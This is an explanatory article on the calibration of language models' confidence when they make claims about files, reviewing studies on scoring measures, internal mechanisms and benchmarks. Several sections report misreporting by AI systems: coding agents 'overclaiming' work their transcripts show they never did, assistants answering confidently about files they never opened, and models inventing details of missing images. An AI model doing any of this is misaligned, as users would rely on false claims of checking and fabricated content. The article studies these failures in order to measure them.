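# Does a language model's confidence track correctness when it makes claims about files?

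## What calibration means for a claim about a file

Calibration is the match between how sure someone claims to be and how often they are right. The idea comes from the study of forecasting. If a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days for which she announced a 70% chance of rain. Researchers now apply the same test to language models, the text-generating programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These assistants often make claims about a particular file, such as a contract, a spreadsheet or a piece of source code. Such claims are harder to assess than rain forecasts because the assistant may not have looked at the file.

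Suppose a user asks what timeout the file `gunicorn.conf.py` sets. Gunicorn is a web server for Python programs, and the timeout is how many seconds a process can be unresponsive before Gunicorn restarts it. The assistant could open the file with one command, but it answers "30 seconds" without looking. Gunicorn's default is 30 seconds, so the answer has a fair chance of being right. An assistant that had opened the file and found the line `timeout = 30` would have given the same answer in the same words.

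### What the model had of the file

A claim's access state is the information the model had about the file when it made the claim. Six states cover most cases, and the same answer can be wrong in a different way in each.

| Access state | What the model had | How "30 seconds" can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Never supplied | Only the request; the upload failed, or the user forgot the attachment | The model has nothing but its training to go on |
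| Reachable but unopened | A file name, perhaps a folder listing | The project does not use the default |
| Partly read | Some lines, such as a search result for "timeout" | A later line sets 120 seconds for the live server |
| Altered by a converter | Text that software extracted from a scan, PDF or screenshot | The converter turned 80 into 30 |
| Changed since it was read | An earlier version | A colleague, or the assistant itself, has edited the line |
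| Read in full | Every line of the current version | The model overlooks or misreads the line |

The model can't tell several of these states apart. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to measure uncertainty in models that act through tools, points out that tools return noisy, partial or stale observations, and that introspection on the model cannot estimate that part of the uncertainty. A bad conversion that yields clean text is hard to detect because the model receives the same "timeout = 30" whether the file contains exactly that or the conversion lost the 80.

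Counting cases requires a rule that separates unopened files from partly read ones. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) gives a rule for coding agents, which are language models that open and edit files and run commands through tools. Content counts as read when a tool call brings it into the model's context, the text the model has available as it writes. A file counts as touched once the agent has read at least one line that occurs in no other file of the test. Seeing only a file's name or path does not qualify. Because this rule is lenient, the researchers also measure what share of the lines the agent read. For each planted defect (an error they put in a file to see whether a review finds it), they check whether every line needed to spot it reached the model. If an agent reads only line 1 of a file, it has touched the file,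 but a defect on line 20 remains unread.

If an assistant reads only the first ten lines of a file and the timeout is set further down, its answer of "30 seconds" is as much a guess as if it had never opened the file. A label for access therefore has to cover the specific passage a claim depends on, because a single label for the whole file can mislead.

Access also determines how a model can resolve its uncertainty. Lin and colleagues use the standard division between uncertainty that more information could remove (epistemic) and noise or ambiguity in the task itself (aleatoric). A model can remove almost all of its uncertainty about an unopened file by running one command. If the project contains two configuration files and the user did not say which one they meant, the model can ask. Either step is much more useful than answering "probably 30 seconds", even if the "probably" is well calibrated.

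### Claims about the file and claims about reading it

Assistants often claim to have checked a fact as well as stating it, as in "I checked the configuration, and the timeout is 30 seconds." Anyone with the file can test the claim about the timeout, but testing the claim about checking requires the transcript, which records the assistant's messages, tool calls and tool results. Either claim can be true when the other is false, since an assistant may give the right number without opening the file, or open it and still give the wrong number.

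Smyth and colleagues call a final response an overclaim when it reports work that the agent's own transcript shows it did not do, whether or not the delivered work is any good. An agent that openly reports an incomplete review has therefore not overclaimed. Their test also doesn't require judging the agent's intent.

The claims also differ in how much doubt is reasonable. Before opening the file, an assistant has good reason to be unsure of the timeout. It has much less excuse for being wrong about whether it opened the file, since the record of its tool calls is normally in its context. A false "I checked" also does extra harm, because a user will reasonably treat it as evidence for the number that follows.

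### Three forms of stated confidence

A model can express confidence with a number ("90% sure"), in words ("probably", "I think") or by asserting something without qualification, and people react to all three. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) notes that developers may implicitly rely on a model's confidence when deciding whether to trust its code, though the confidence a model puts into words may reflect habits of language more than real uncertainty.

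Numerical confidence is the easiest kind to score but the least common in ordinary use, since few users ask for it. Confidence expressed in words has to be converted to a probability before it can be scored. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes its conversions from a meta-analysis of how people understand 35 common expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". Such averages hide a good deal of disagreement between readers. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), Tao, Yeh and colleagues collected ratings for thousands of hedged sentences and concede that 30% and 70% would both be reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple".

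The flat assertion is the hardest of the three and matters most for claims about files. "30 seconds" contains no probability, so an evaluator has to assign one to compare the claim with the outcome. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, define the "perceived decisiveness" of an assertion as the probability a reader would give that it is true, judging only from the response. In practice, a second model often takes the reader's place. *MetaFaith* (2025) includes the instructions for such a judge, which rates assertiveness from 0 to 1 and should rate "This is certainly the case" higher than "This might be the case". Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared a judge of this type with human raters and found a correlation of 0.88 on short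 texts.

A confident tone may not mean 100% confidence. In data from Tao and colleagues, five people rated the confidence of one unhedged sentence, about where two people first met, at 80, 70, 75, 85 and 78 out of 100, an average of about 78. But when the same researchers had models write sample sentences, the flat statements appeared under the label "high confidence", which the researchers set to 1 in one version of their training data. If an assistant makes 20 flat assertions and 12 are correct, its overconfidence is 18 percentage points if a flat assertion means 78%, and 40 points if it means certainty. A study that scores flat assertions should therefore state what confidence level it assigns to them.

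An assistant may also abstain, for example by saying "I haven't opened that file, so I can't say." Tao and colleagues count such answers as zero confidence when they measure how well confidence separates right from wrong, and leave them out when they measure calibration. The instructions in *MetaFaith* give a response that dodges the question a decisiveness of 1.0. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test made of four-option questions, replaces refusals with a random answer at 25% confidence, because dropping them would make the models that refuse most often on hard questions look better. A question about a timeout has no list of options, so it has no equivalent chance level to use. An evaluator who drops abstentions should at least report how many there were, because otherwise an assistant could earn a perfect calibration score by answering one easy question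 and declining nineteen.

All of this concerns the certainty a model expresses. Researchers also estimate a model's internal confidence, for instance by checking whether it repeats the same answer when asked again. Gani and colleagues call the match between internal and expressed confidence "faithful calibration". "Calibration" alone means that confidence matches correctness.

### Measuring the match

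*Beyond Confidence* (2026), a study of models that work on code, gives the usual formal definition. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence p between 0 and 1,

Pr(correct | confidence = p) = p.

Calibration is a property of a group of claims, so a single wrong claim can't show that a model is overconfident. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) illustrates overconfidence with a model that was "93% sure" Geoffrey Hinton had received a certain award in 2010, when the recipient was Michio Sugeno. But even if a model is well calibrated, about seven in every hundred claims it makes with 93% confidence will be wrong.

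With a finite batch nobody can check every value of p, so researchers use summaries. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts N claims into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of claims in group b, and the sum runs over all the groups. The Brier score, which doesn't use groups, is the mean of (c − y)² over all claims, where c is the stated probability and y is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures.

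Discrimination, which is separate from calibration, is how well stated confidence distinguishes a model's correct claims from its wrong ones. The common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at ranking correct claims above wrong ones, and 1 means perfect separation.

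Three imaginary assistants show how these measures differ. Each makes 20 claims about files and gets 12 right. Always-90 gives every claim 90% confidence, and Always-60 gives every claim 60%. Split gives 90% to ten claims about files it opened, and nine of those are right. It gives 30% to ten guesses about files it did not open, and three of those are right.

| Assistant | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
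|---|---|---|---|
| Always-90 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Always-60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Split | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

All of Always-90's claims fall into one group with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.6, so its calibration error is 0.30. Its twelve correct claims each add (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to its Brier total and its eight wrong ones each add 0.81, for a total of 6.6, or 0.33 per claim. Split has two groups, and confidence equals accuracy in both, so its calibration error is zero. Its Brier total is 0.9 for the opened files plus 2.1 for the guesses, which makes 3.0, or 0.15 per claim.

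Always-60 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which claims to check. Suppose the user has time to verify ten of the twenty claims. With Always-60, a random choice of ten will catch four of the eight errors on average. With Split, the user can check the ten claims marked 30% and catch seven. Lin and colleagues note more generally that a predictor that always states its own average accuracy is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which predictions are more likely to be correct. Some real systems also give near-constant confidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering over documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90–100, while Anthropic's Fable 5 varied its confidence more.

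The differences in Brier score can be explained by a formula from the meteorologist Allan Murphy, which Lin and colleagues recount. The score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating easy cases from hard ones, plus a term that depends only on the overall share of correct claims. That last term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three assistants. Always-90 also has a penalty of 0.09, Always-60 has neither penalty nor credit, and Split has no penalty and a credit of 0.09.

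Because of the base-rate term, comparing Brier scores across different sets of questions can be misleading. On the four-option questions of *ConfidenceBench*, pure guessing at a stated 25% has an expected score of 0.1875, which is better than the 0.24 of Always-60, even though Always-60 is right more than twice as often. The comparison is fair when the questions are the same, and calibration and accuracy still diverge in that case. Five of the fifteen models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested scored worse than the guessing baseline, though some of them had reasonable accuracy.

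ECE's main weakness is that it depends on how the claims are grouped. Suppose Split's labels were swapped, so that it said 30% about the files it opened and 90% about its guesses. With all twenty claims in one group, average confidence and accuracy would both still be 60%, so the calibration error would be zero. With two groups, it would be 0.60. The Brier score, which doesn't use groups, would be a poor 0.51. No serious study would use one group, but Lin and colleagues report that ordinary choices about the number and width of groups can change which method scores best. Small samples also inflate ECE. An assistant that always says 60%, and whose true accuracy is 60%, will show an average error of about 0.09 on a test of twenty claims through chance alone.

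For claims about files, the most revealing grouping is by whether the model opened the file. Suppose the twelve correct claims of Always-60 break down as Split's do, with nine of ten correct from opened files and three of ten from guesses. Always-60 is then calibrated overall, but it is 30 points underconfident on opened files and 30 points overconfident on unopened ones, where a user needs the warning. Lin and colleagues found a similar problem when they measured agents over long tasks, where averaging over all stages hid overconfidence that appeared only late. Split's advantage comes entirely from marking which files it opened, so a user with the transcript could recover most of it without any stated confidence.

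### Correct and grounded

Every measure so far scores a claim as right or wrong, so the guess of "30 seconds" counts as correct whenever the file happens to contain 30. Those measures leave out whether the claim is grounded, meaning that it rests on file content that reached the model. A grounded claim can still be wrong. With the stale version and the bad scan, the assistant faithfully reports what it received, but what it received was wrong.

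Research on citations makes the same distinction. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) observes that an answer can be correct while the sources it cites do not support it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), Wallat, Heuss and colleagues also ask whether the cited document played any part in producing the answer. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model may say "Berlin" from memory and then cite a document that supports the answer but had no effect on it. They call a citation faithful only if the document was among those supplied, supports the statement, and causally affected it.

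Their experiment used Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. They took short phrases that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", pasted them into other documents where they explained nothing, and asked the questions again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random one, and in 57% when it was a relevant document that the model had not cited before. This shows, for one 2024 model, that matching words can be enough to make the model cite a document. Because the documents were built to mislead the model, the results do not mean that 57% of ordinary citations are spurious. They also do not show that the answers came from memory, since the model could have used the right passage and then cited the wrong one.

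An easy first test of a claim about a file is to check the transcript. If the timeout line never entered the context, the claim cannot rest on it. If the line did enter, the model may have relied on it or may have repeated what it would have said anyway, and finding out which requires an intervention. Wallat and colleagues propose altering the relevant information. Here, that means changing the line to `timeout = 47` in a copy of the project and asking again. If the assistant still answers 30 with the new line in its context, it was not relying on the file.

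Ungrounded claims can be correct surprisingly often. *ConfidenceBench* includes questions that only someone who was there could answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The stronger models gave their answers 25% confidence, the rate of blind guessing among four options, but were right far more often than that, presumably because the wording and the options carried hints. File names also carry hints. Three of Split's ten guesses were right, so Split scores 12 out of 20 if all correct claims count, but at most 9 if they must also be grounded.

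An assistant that hasn't opened `gunicorn.conf.py` can guess from the file's name that the timeout is 30 seconds, Gunicorn's default. The guess is right in every project that kept the default. But people often write a timeout line because the default didn't suit them, and in those projects the assistant gives the same answer just as confidently and is wrong.

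## How a model comes to state a confidence

Suppose the user asks the assistant that guessed "30 seconds" how sure it is, and it replies "90%". A researcher with access to the model could also get a confidence figure by looking up the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer, or by asking the same question many times and counting how often it answers "30". The three figures can differ widely for the same answer.

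### Token probabilities, repeated samples and stated numbers

A language model writes one token, which is a word or a piece of one, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. After "The timeout is", the model might give "30" a probability of 0.80 and "60" a probability of 0.12, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. If an answer has several tokens, researchers have to combine their probabilities. Multiplying them makes long answers look doubtful, since ten tokens at 0.9 each give a product of only 0.35. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual correction, which raises the product to the power 1/T for an answer of T tokens and gives 0.9 in this example. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) averages the probabilities instead.

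A model computes token probabilities whether or not anyone asks about confidence, but many commercial services don't show them to users. These probabilities also measure how likely the model was to write particular words, which isn't quite the same as how likely the claim is to be true. If "30 seconds", "thirty seconds" and "half a minute" split the probability between them, each has a lower probability than the answer they all express. One remedy is to ask the model whether its answer is correct and read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) computes the resulting confidence, P(True), as P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

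Repeated sampling means asking the same question several times with some randomness in the choice of tokens. If eight of ten answers are 30, the agreement is 80%. Semantic entropy refines this by grouping answers that mean the same thing and measuring how widely the probability spreads over the groups. Sampling takes several times as much computing as a single answer, and it only measures how stable the answer is. An assistant that hasn't opened the file and always falls back on Gunicorn's default will give the same answer all ten times, even if the file sets 120.

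When a user asks the model how confident it is, it writes "90%" the same way it wrote "30 seconds", by continuing the text one token at a time. The 90% need not match the probability of 0.80 that the model gave to "30". *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) notes that the stated number may reflect patterns from training, the phrasing of the prompt or the fluency of the preceding reasoning.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities in 30 openly available models. On eight tasks with fixed answer options, the models rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The correlation between the two measures averaged only 0.135 across individual answers, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 none. It rose to 0.48 when the researchers averaged each measure for every combination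 of model, task and prompt. Stated confidence can therefore be higher in settings where token probabilities are higher, but still give a user little idea of which individual answers are shaky.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compared several confidence signals on the same 1,000 trivia questions, using Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than chance. The spread of probabilities over the answer's first token reached 0.701. Counting how many of ten sampled answers were correct gave 0.999, but that count requires an answer key. Without the key, a user can see only whether the samples agree, and they can agree on a wrong answer.

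Stated confidence is sometimes a better guide to correctness than token probabilities. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on maths problems. Token probabilities had a calibration error of 68 to 75 percentage points, compared with 15 to 36 for stated confidence.

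### What happens inside the model

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can read these numbers, alter them and watch how the output changes. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used such methods in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* to test whether a model works out the confidence it states only when someone asks, or does so while answering and retrieves the result later. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions, with further tests on maths problems, exam questions and two other models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small 24B.

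Their results favour the second possibility. The important position was the line break straight after the answer, which the model processes before it reaches the request for a rating. In one experiment, the researchers copied the activations at that position from a question with a low rating into a question with a high one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Copying between two high-rated questions had no such effect.

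Kumaran and colleagues also cut the link between the position where the model writes its rating and the words of the question and answer. This changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than cutting a link to an irrelevant position. Cutting the link to the line break changed up to 21%, but only with a short prompt. With a longer prompt, the model seems to have used other routes to pass on the information, and they describe storage and retrieval as the dominant mechanism rather than the only one.

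The stored information is more than a summary of token probabilities. Six measures of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence that the activations encode an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

Miao and Ungar investigated why a model's stated confidence is often less accurate than one might expect if the model evaluates its own answers. They gave three models maths problems, exam questions, trivia and questions built around common misconceptions. First they asked only for answers and trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations, to predict what share of 50 attempts at each question would be correct. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the true share. Then they asked for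 a confidence rating without an answer and trained a second probe to predict the rating.

Each probe defines a direction in the space of activations. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles, and here it stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Two single directions can be at right angles even when the underlying information overlaps, so Miao and Ungar repeated the comparison with ten directions for each quantity. The two sets of directions were about as far apart as random sets. This suggests that the model represents its chance of being right largely separately from the confidence it will state.

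The separation depends partly on the prompt. When the researchers instead defined the directions by contrasting high cases with low ones, the cosine was +0.26 if the prompt asked only for a rating and −0.63 if it asked for both a rating and a solution. They attribute the reversal to interference from reasoning. But written reasoning cannot be the cause, because the combined prompt asks for the rating first and they read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything.

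Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to correct the stated number. For each question, the probe estimates the model's chance of success, and the researchers push the activations along the confidence direction until the stated confidence should match that estimate. They report a four- to sevenfold improvement in calibration. Their results on maths problems vary more than that:

| Model | Calibration error before | After | Factor |
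|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 | 3.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 3.3 | 10.6 |

Miao and Ungar's conclusion that the models have the knowledge but fail to express it goes slightly beyond what their experiment shows. A probe learns from questions whose answers the researchers already know, so its success shows that the activations contain information about accuracy, but doesn't show whether the model could use that information without outside help. The correction also requires access to the activations, which users of a commercial assistant don't have.

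In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), Zhao, He and colleagues traced overconfidence to specific parts of two models with 3 billion parameters. For questions that a model had answered wrongly with high confidence, they replaced the wrong answer with the right one and looked for the components whose activity changed the confidence rating. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74–79% of the models' preference for high ratings over low ones on these questions.

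*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) questions whether stated confidence is an estimate of correctness. Four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence. They later saw each answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". Confidence stated in verbal categories predicted this later choice better than it predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13 in AUROC. The gap was 0.20 for numerical ratings and only 0.02 for token probabilities.

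Such a gap could arise even if stated confidence were only an estimate of correctness, because a model might withhold every answer it rated below some threshold. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that overlaps with token probabilities. The remainder still predicted whether the model would keep its answer, but barely predicted whether the answer was right. A stated confidence of 95% is therefore better evidence that the assistant will keep its answer of "30 seconds" than that the file contains 30.

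### How well current models do

In 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans showed that GPT-3 could learn to express calibrated uncertainty in words. That same year, Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was fairly well calibrated for large models on many tasks. *Not One Belief* (2026) recounts both findings and adds that, without special training, models often state confidence that is too high. Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that asking a model for its confidence could work better than using token probabilities. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes this result as holding for models with instruction training.

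*ConfidenceBench* is a more recent test of 200 multiple-choice questions, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote and kept private to keep them out of training data. Fifty concern physical scenes, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Fifty are precise calculations, fifty ask for a particular word in a well-known book, and fifty are unanswerable, like the question about the kiosk in Madrid. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100 with each answer. All fifteen are older than GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.

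The table shows the three best models and the five that scored worse than the random baseline of 0.1875. The last column, which is not in the paper, is accuracy × (1 − accuracy). This is the score each model would get if it always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence, as Always-60 does.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
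| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues rank Claude Opus 4.6 as the best calibrated. The two models' Brier scores are the same after rounding, with Opus slightly ahead before it. Gemini made fewer mistakes, so it would have scored 0.143 with the same confidence on every answer, and its stated confidence lowered that by 0.040. Opus made more mistakes, but its confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones, which lowered its score by 0.079 compared with constant confidence. Opus also had a lower calibration error, at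 0.069 against 0.086.

Stating the same confidence for every answer is a fairer comparison than the random baseline, because a guesser that states its true odds can get a better Brier score than a far more accurate model. By that standard, the confidence stated by Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash was slightly useful, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's made no difference. Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored better by giving one well-chosen confidence level every time. Flash-Lite's confidence was nearly always either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it was badly overconfident about physical scenes and book passages. It was one of Google's newest models in the test, so calibration doesn't reliably improve with each release.

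A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, with 70.5% accuracy. This result comes from only one person, but it suggests that the best models' confidence is about as informative as a careful human's on questions like these.

Small models do much worse. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters 524 trivia questions each. On average, the models gave 91.7% of their answers a confidence of 95% or more. Two never stated a confidence below 50% in more than 500 answers. AUROC values ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, so the few lower ratings carried some information about correctness, but a program that acts on confidence can do little with a rating that rarely changes.

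Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, can have the same problem. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, collected ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on a set of maths problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 50%, and the ratings clustered at high values even for wrong answers. These models are fairly small, so their size may explain the result as much as their reasoning does.

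Studies disagree about whether more reasoning improves a model's stated confidence. In *ConfidenceBench*, where lower scores are better, GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but scored 0.121 at high. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) cites Yoon and colleagues, who found that reasoning improved how models express confidence. But *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites Lacombe and colleagues, who found that accuracy fell sharply with longer reasoning while confidence stayed high.

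Studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text. Reasoning made token probabilities worse calibrated in most settings, but it made agreement between samples better calibrated in all sixteen comparisons. Token probabilities probably got worse because once a model's working ends in "so the timeout is 30", the model is almost certain to give "30" as its answer, however poor the working was. *CALIBER* (2026) also points out that confidence stated before reasoning concerns whether the model can solve the question, while confidence stated afterwards concerns the particular answer it reached.

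*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined 15,282 pieces of reasoning from 15 models and found that training for reasoning makes models acknowledge uncertainty more often as they work. These remarks often had no relation to whether the answer was right. Where there was a relation, doubt tended to go with wrong answers.

### The effect of how one asks

A low score may partly reflect the prompt. The best evidence that stated confidence is useful comes from larger models with prompts that suit them. In experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B had an AUROC of 0.71 when it chose from a list of confidence categories and 0.68 when it gave a digit from 0 to 9. Its calibration errors were 0.12 and 0.17, respectively. The ratings are far from perfect, but they help to identify wrong answers.

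No format works for every model. When Cacioli gave the seven small models a similar list of ten categories, five of them answered fewer than 5% of the trivia questions correctly. The same models had answered 59–76% correctly when asked for their confidence as a percentage. Larger models can also fail to give a usable number. In Kumaran's experiments, Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 to more than 98% of its answers on one set of exam questions.

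Giving a model a list of possible answers can greatly reduce its calibration error. Chhikara asked GPT-4o short factual questions and found a calibration error of 0.450. When the prompt included the correct answer and three wrong ones, the error fell to 0.037, but accuracy also rose from 35% to 73%. Since the gap between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed the calibration error, average confidence can have fallen by roughly ten points at most. The error therefore fell mainly because the list made the questions easier, and on an easy trivia set the same change made GPT-4o's calibration slightly worse. Someone asking what timeout a file sets can't offer such a list without already having the right value.

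A model can supply its own alternatives instead. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* applied P(True) to several competing answers to each question. With Qwen3-8B, the total confidence across the alternatives tended to be higher when the model's own answer was wrong. In the Gunicorn case, a user could ask separately about 30, 60 and 120 seconds. If the assistant is 80% sure of each, its confidence in any of them doesn't deserve much trust.

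Small changes in wording can raise a model's stated confidence without making it more informative. Zhang and colleagues put criticism, praise or irrelevant text before the question and found that these cues inflated stated confidence without bringing it closer to the token probabilities. In *Not One Belief*, changes in stated confidence over a conversation came mostly from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and followed the number of turns rather than the evidence. Most tests use a single prompt, as *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) observes, so their scores reflect the prompt as well as the model.

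How overconfident a model is can also depend on how it expresses its confidence. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) compared numbers, hedging words and refusals to answer in Qwen3-4B. The model was overconfident in all three, and most overconfident when it gave numbers.

### Remembered facts and unopened files

Almost all of this evidence concerns questions that a model answers from memory. Cacioli and Chhikara both used a version of their trivia set that leaves out the supporting documents. The questions most like ones about files are in the book category of *ConfidenceBench*, which asks, for instance, for the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. The models had to recall or guess the word without being able to look in the book.

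CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, is a partial exception in Zhang and colleagues' study. Stated confidence followed semantic entropy less closely there than on trivia. The researchers suggest that the looser form of the answers is responsible, so the result is weak evidence about reading itself.

The experiments on models' internals give a reason for concern about claims about unopened files. If stated confidence reflects how well an answer fits the question, an assistant could state 90% confidence that Gunicorn's timeout is 30 seconds whether or not it has opened `gunicorn.conf.py`, because "30 seconds" fits the question very well either way. None of these experiments compared a model's stated confidence before and after it opened a file.

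## When the file was never supplied

Suppose a user writes "What timeout does the attached `gunicorn.conf.py` set?" but the upload fails. The model receives only the text of the request. It can infer from that text what such a file usually contains, so it answers "The file sets a timeout of 30 seconds." A user who thinks the upload worked has no reason to doubt the answer.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) studies models that handle both images and text. It uses the term "mirage" for a confident description of a missing input, as distinct from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds false details to an input it does have. A mirage can be correct in every detail even though the model has no input to base it on.

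Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to how models are trained to answer questions about images. Each training example has an image, a question and an answer, and training rewards the model for giving that answer a high probability. If the question alone makes the answer easy to predict, a model that ignores the image does nearly as well as one that uses it. The difference in training loss is the conditional mutual information I(A; V | Q), which is how much the image V reveals about the answer A once the question Q is known. Every training example also includes a relevant image, so training doesn't teach the model what to do without one.

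Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model then behaves as if it had filled in the image from the question:

p(answer | question, no image) = Σ p(answer | question, image) × p(image | question)

The sum runs over the images that might plausibly accompany the question. To apply it to the timeout, suppose a model's training implies that 60% of such files set 30 seconds, 25% set 60 and 15% set 120. Averaging over the possible files gives "30" a probability of 0.60, which leaves a reasonable amount of doubt. But the researchers then approximate the average by the single most likely image. A model that did the same with files would treat the 30-second file as the real one and be almost certain. The formula is an assumption about how models behave, and the accompanying experiments used blank and wrong images, not missing ones. Before the researchers trained them to decline, ten models responded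 to those images with mirages 45–88% of the time.

### Questions about images that aren't there

Asadi and colleagues built a test called Phantom-0, which has 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, bird photographs, circuit diagrams and number plates. They sent each question through the developers' APIs, with no image and no other instructions, to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They added "Answer based on the image" to a few questions that a model could otherwise have taken as general ones.

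GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed any doubt, and replies that did neither counted as mirages. On average, the models gave mirages more than 60% of the time. GPT-5 didn't check whether a reply described an image, so the measure may include some replies that didn't. But many of the published examples clearly did. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas number plate, "BYR 3342", and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When the researchers asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 identified kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle, and both listed visible features to support their answers.

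The researchers repeated the test with an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence in the data. Evaluators often use this kind of instruction because it improves accuracy when there is an image. With the instruction but no image, most models gave mirages 90–100% of the time. The instruction implies that there is some visual evidence. A user who writes "answer only from the attached contract" may have the same effect on a model that never received the contract.

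Models noticed the missing image more often in the developers' own chat apps, which Asadi and colleagues take as a sign that the apps include some protection. The protection seemed to disappear when the prompt contained a line such as "Number of attachments: 1". Software that adds such a line automatically could still add it when an upload fails.

Models sometimes fill in missing content with something out of the ordinary. In another experiment, the researchers told Gemini 3 Pro that there was one attachment and asked it to describe a medical image and give a final diagnosis, repeating this 200 times for each of five kinds of image. Diagnoses of disease outnumbered "normal" answers and responses with no diagnosis combined, though both of those were common. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The request for a diagnosis may have encouraged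 the model to find a disease. Ahmed and colleagues offer another explanation, that images tend to enter training collections because they show something noteworthy.

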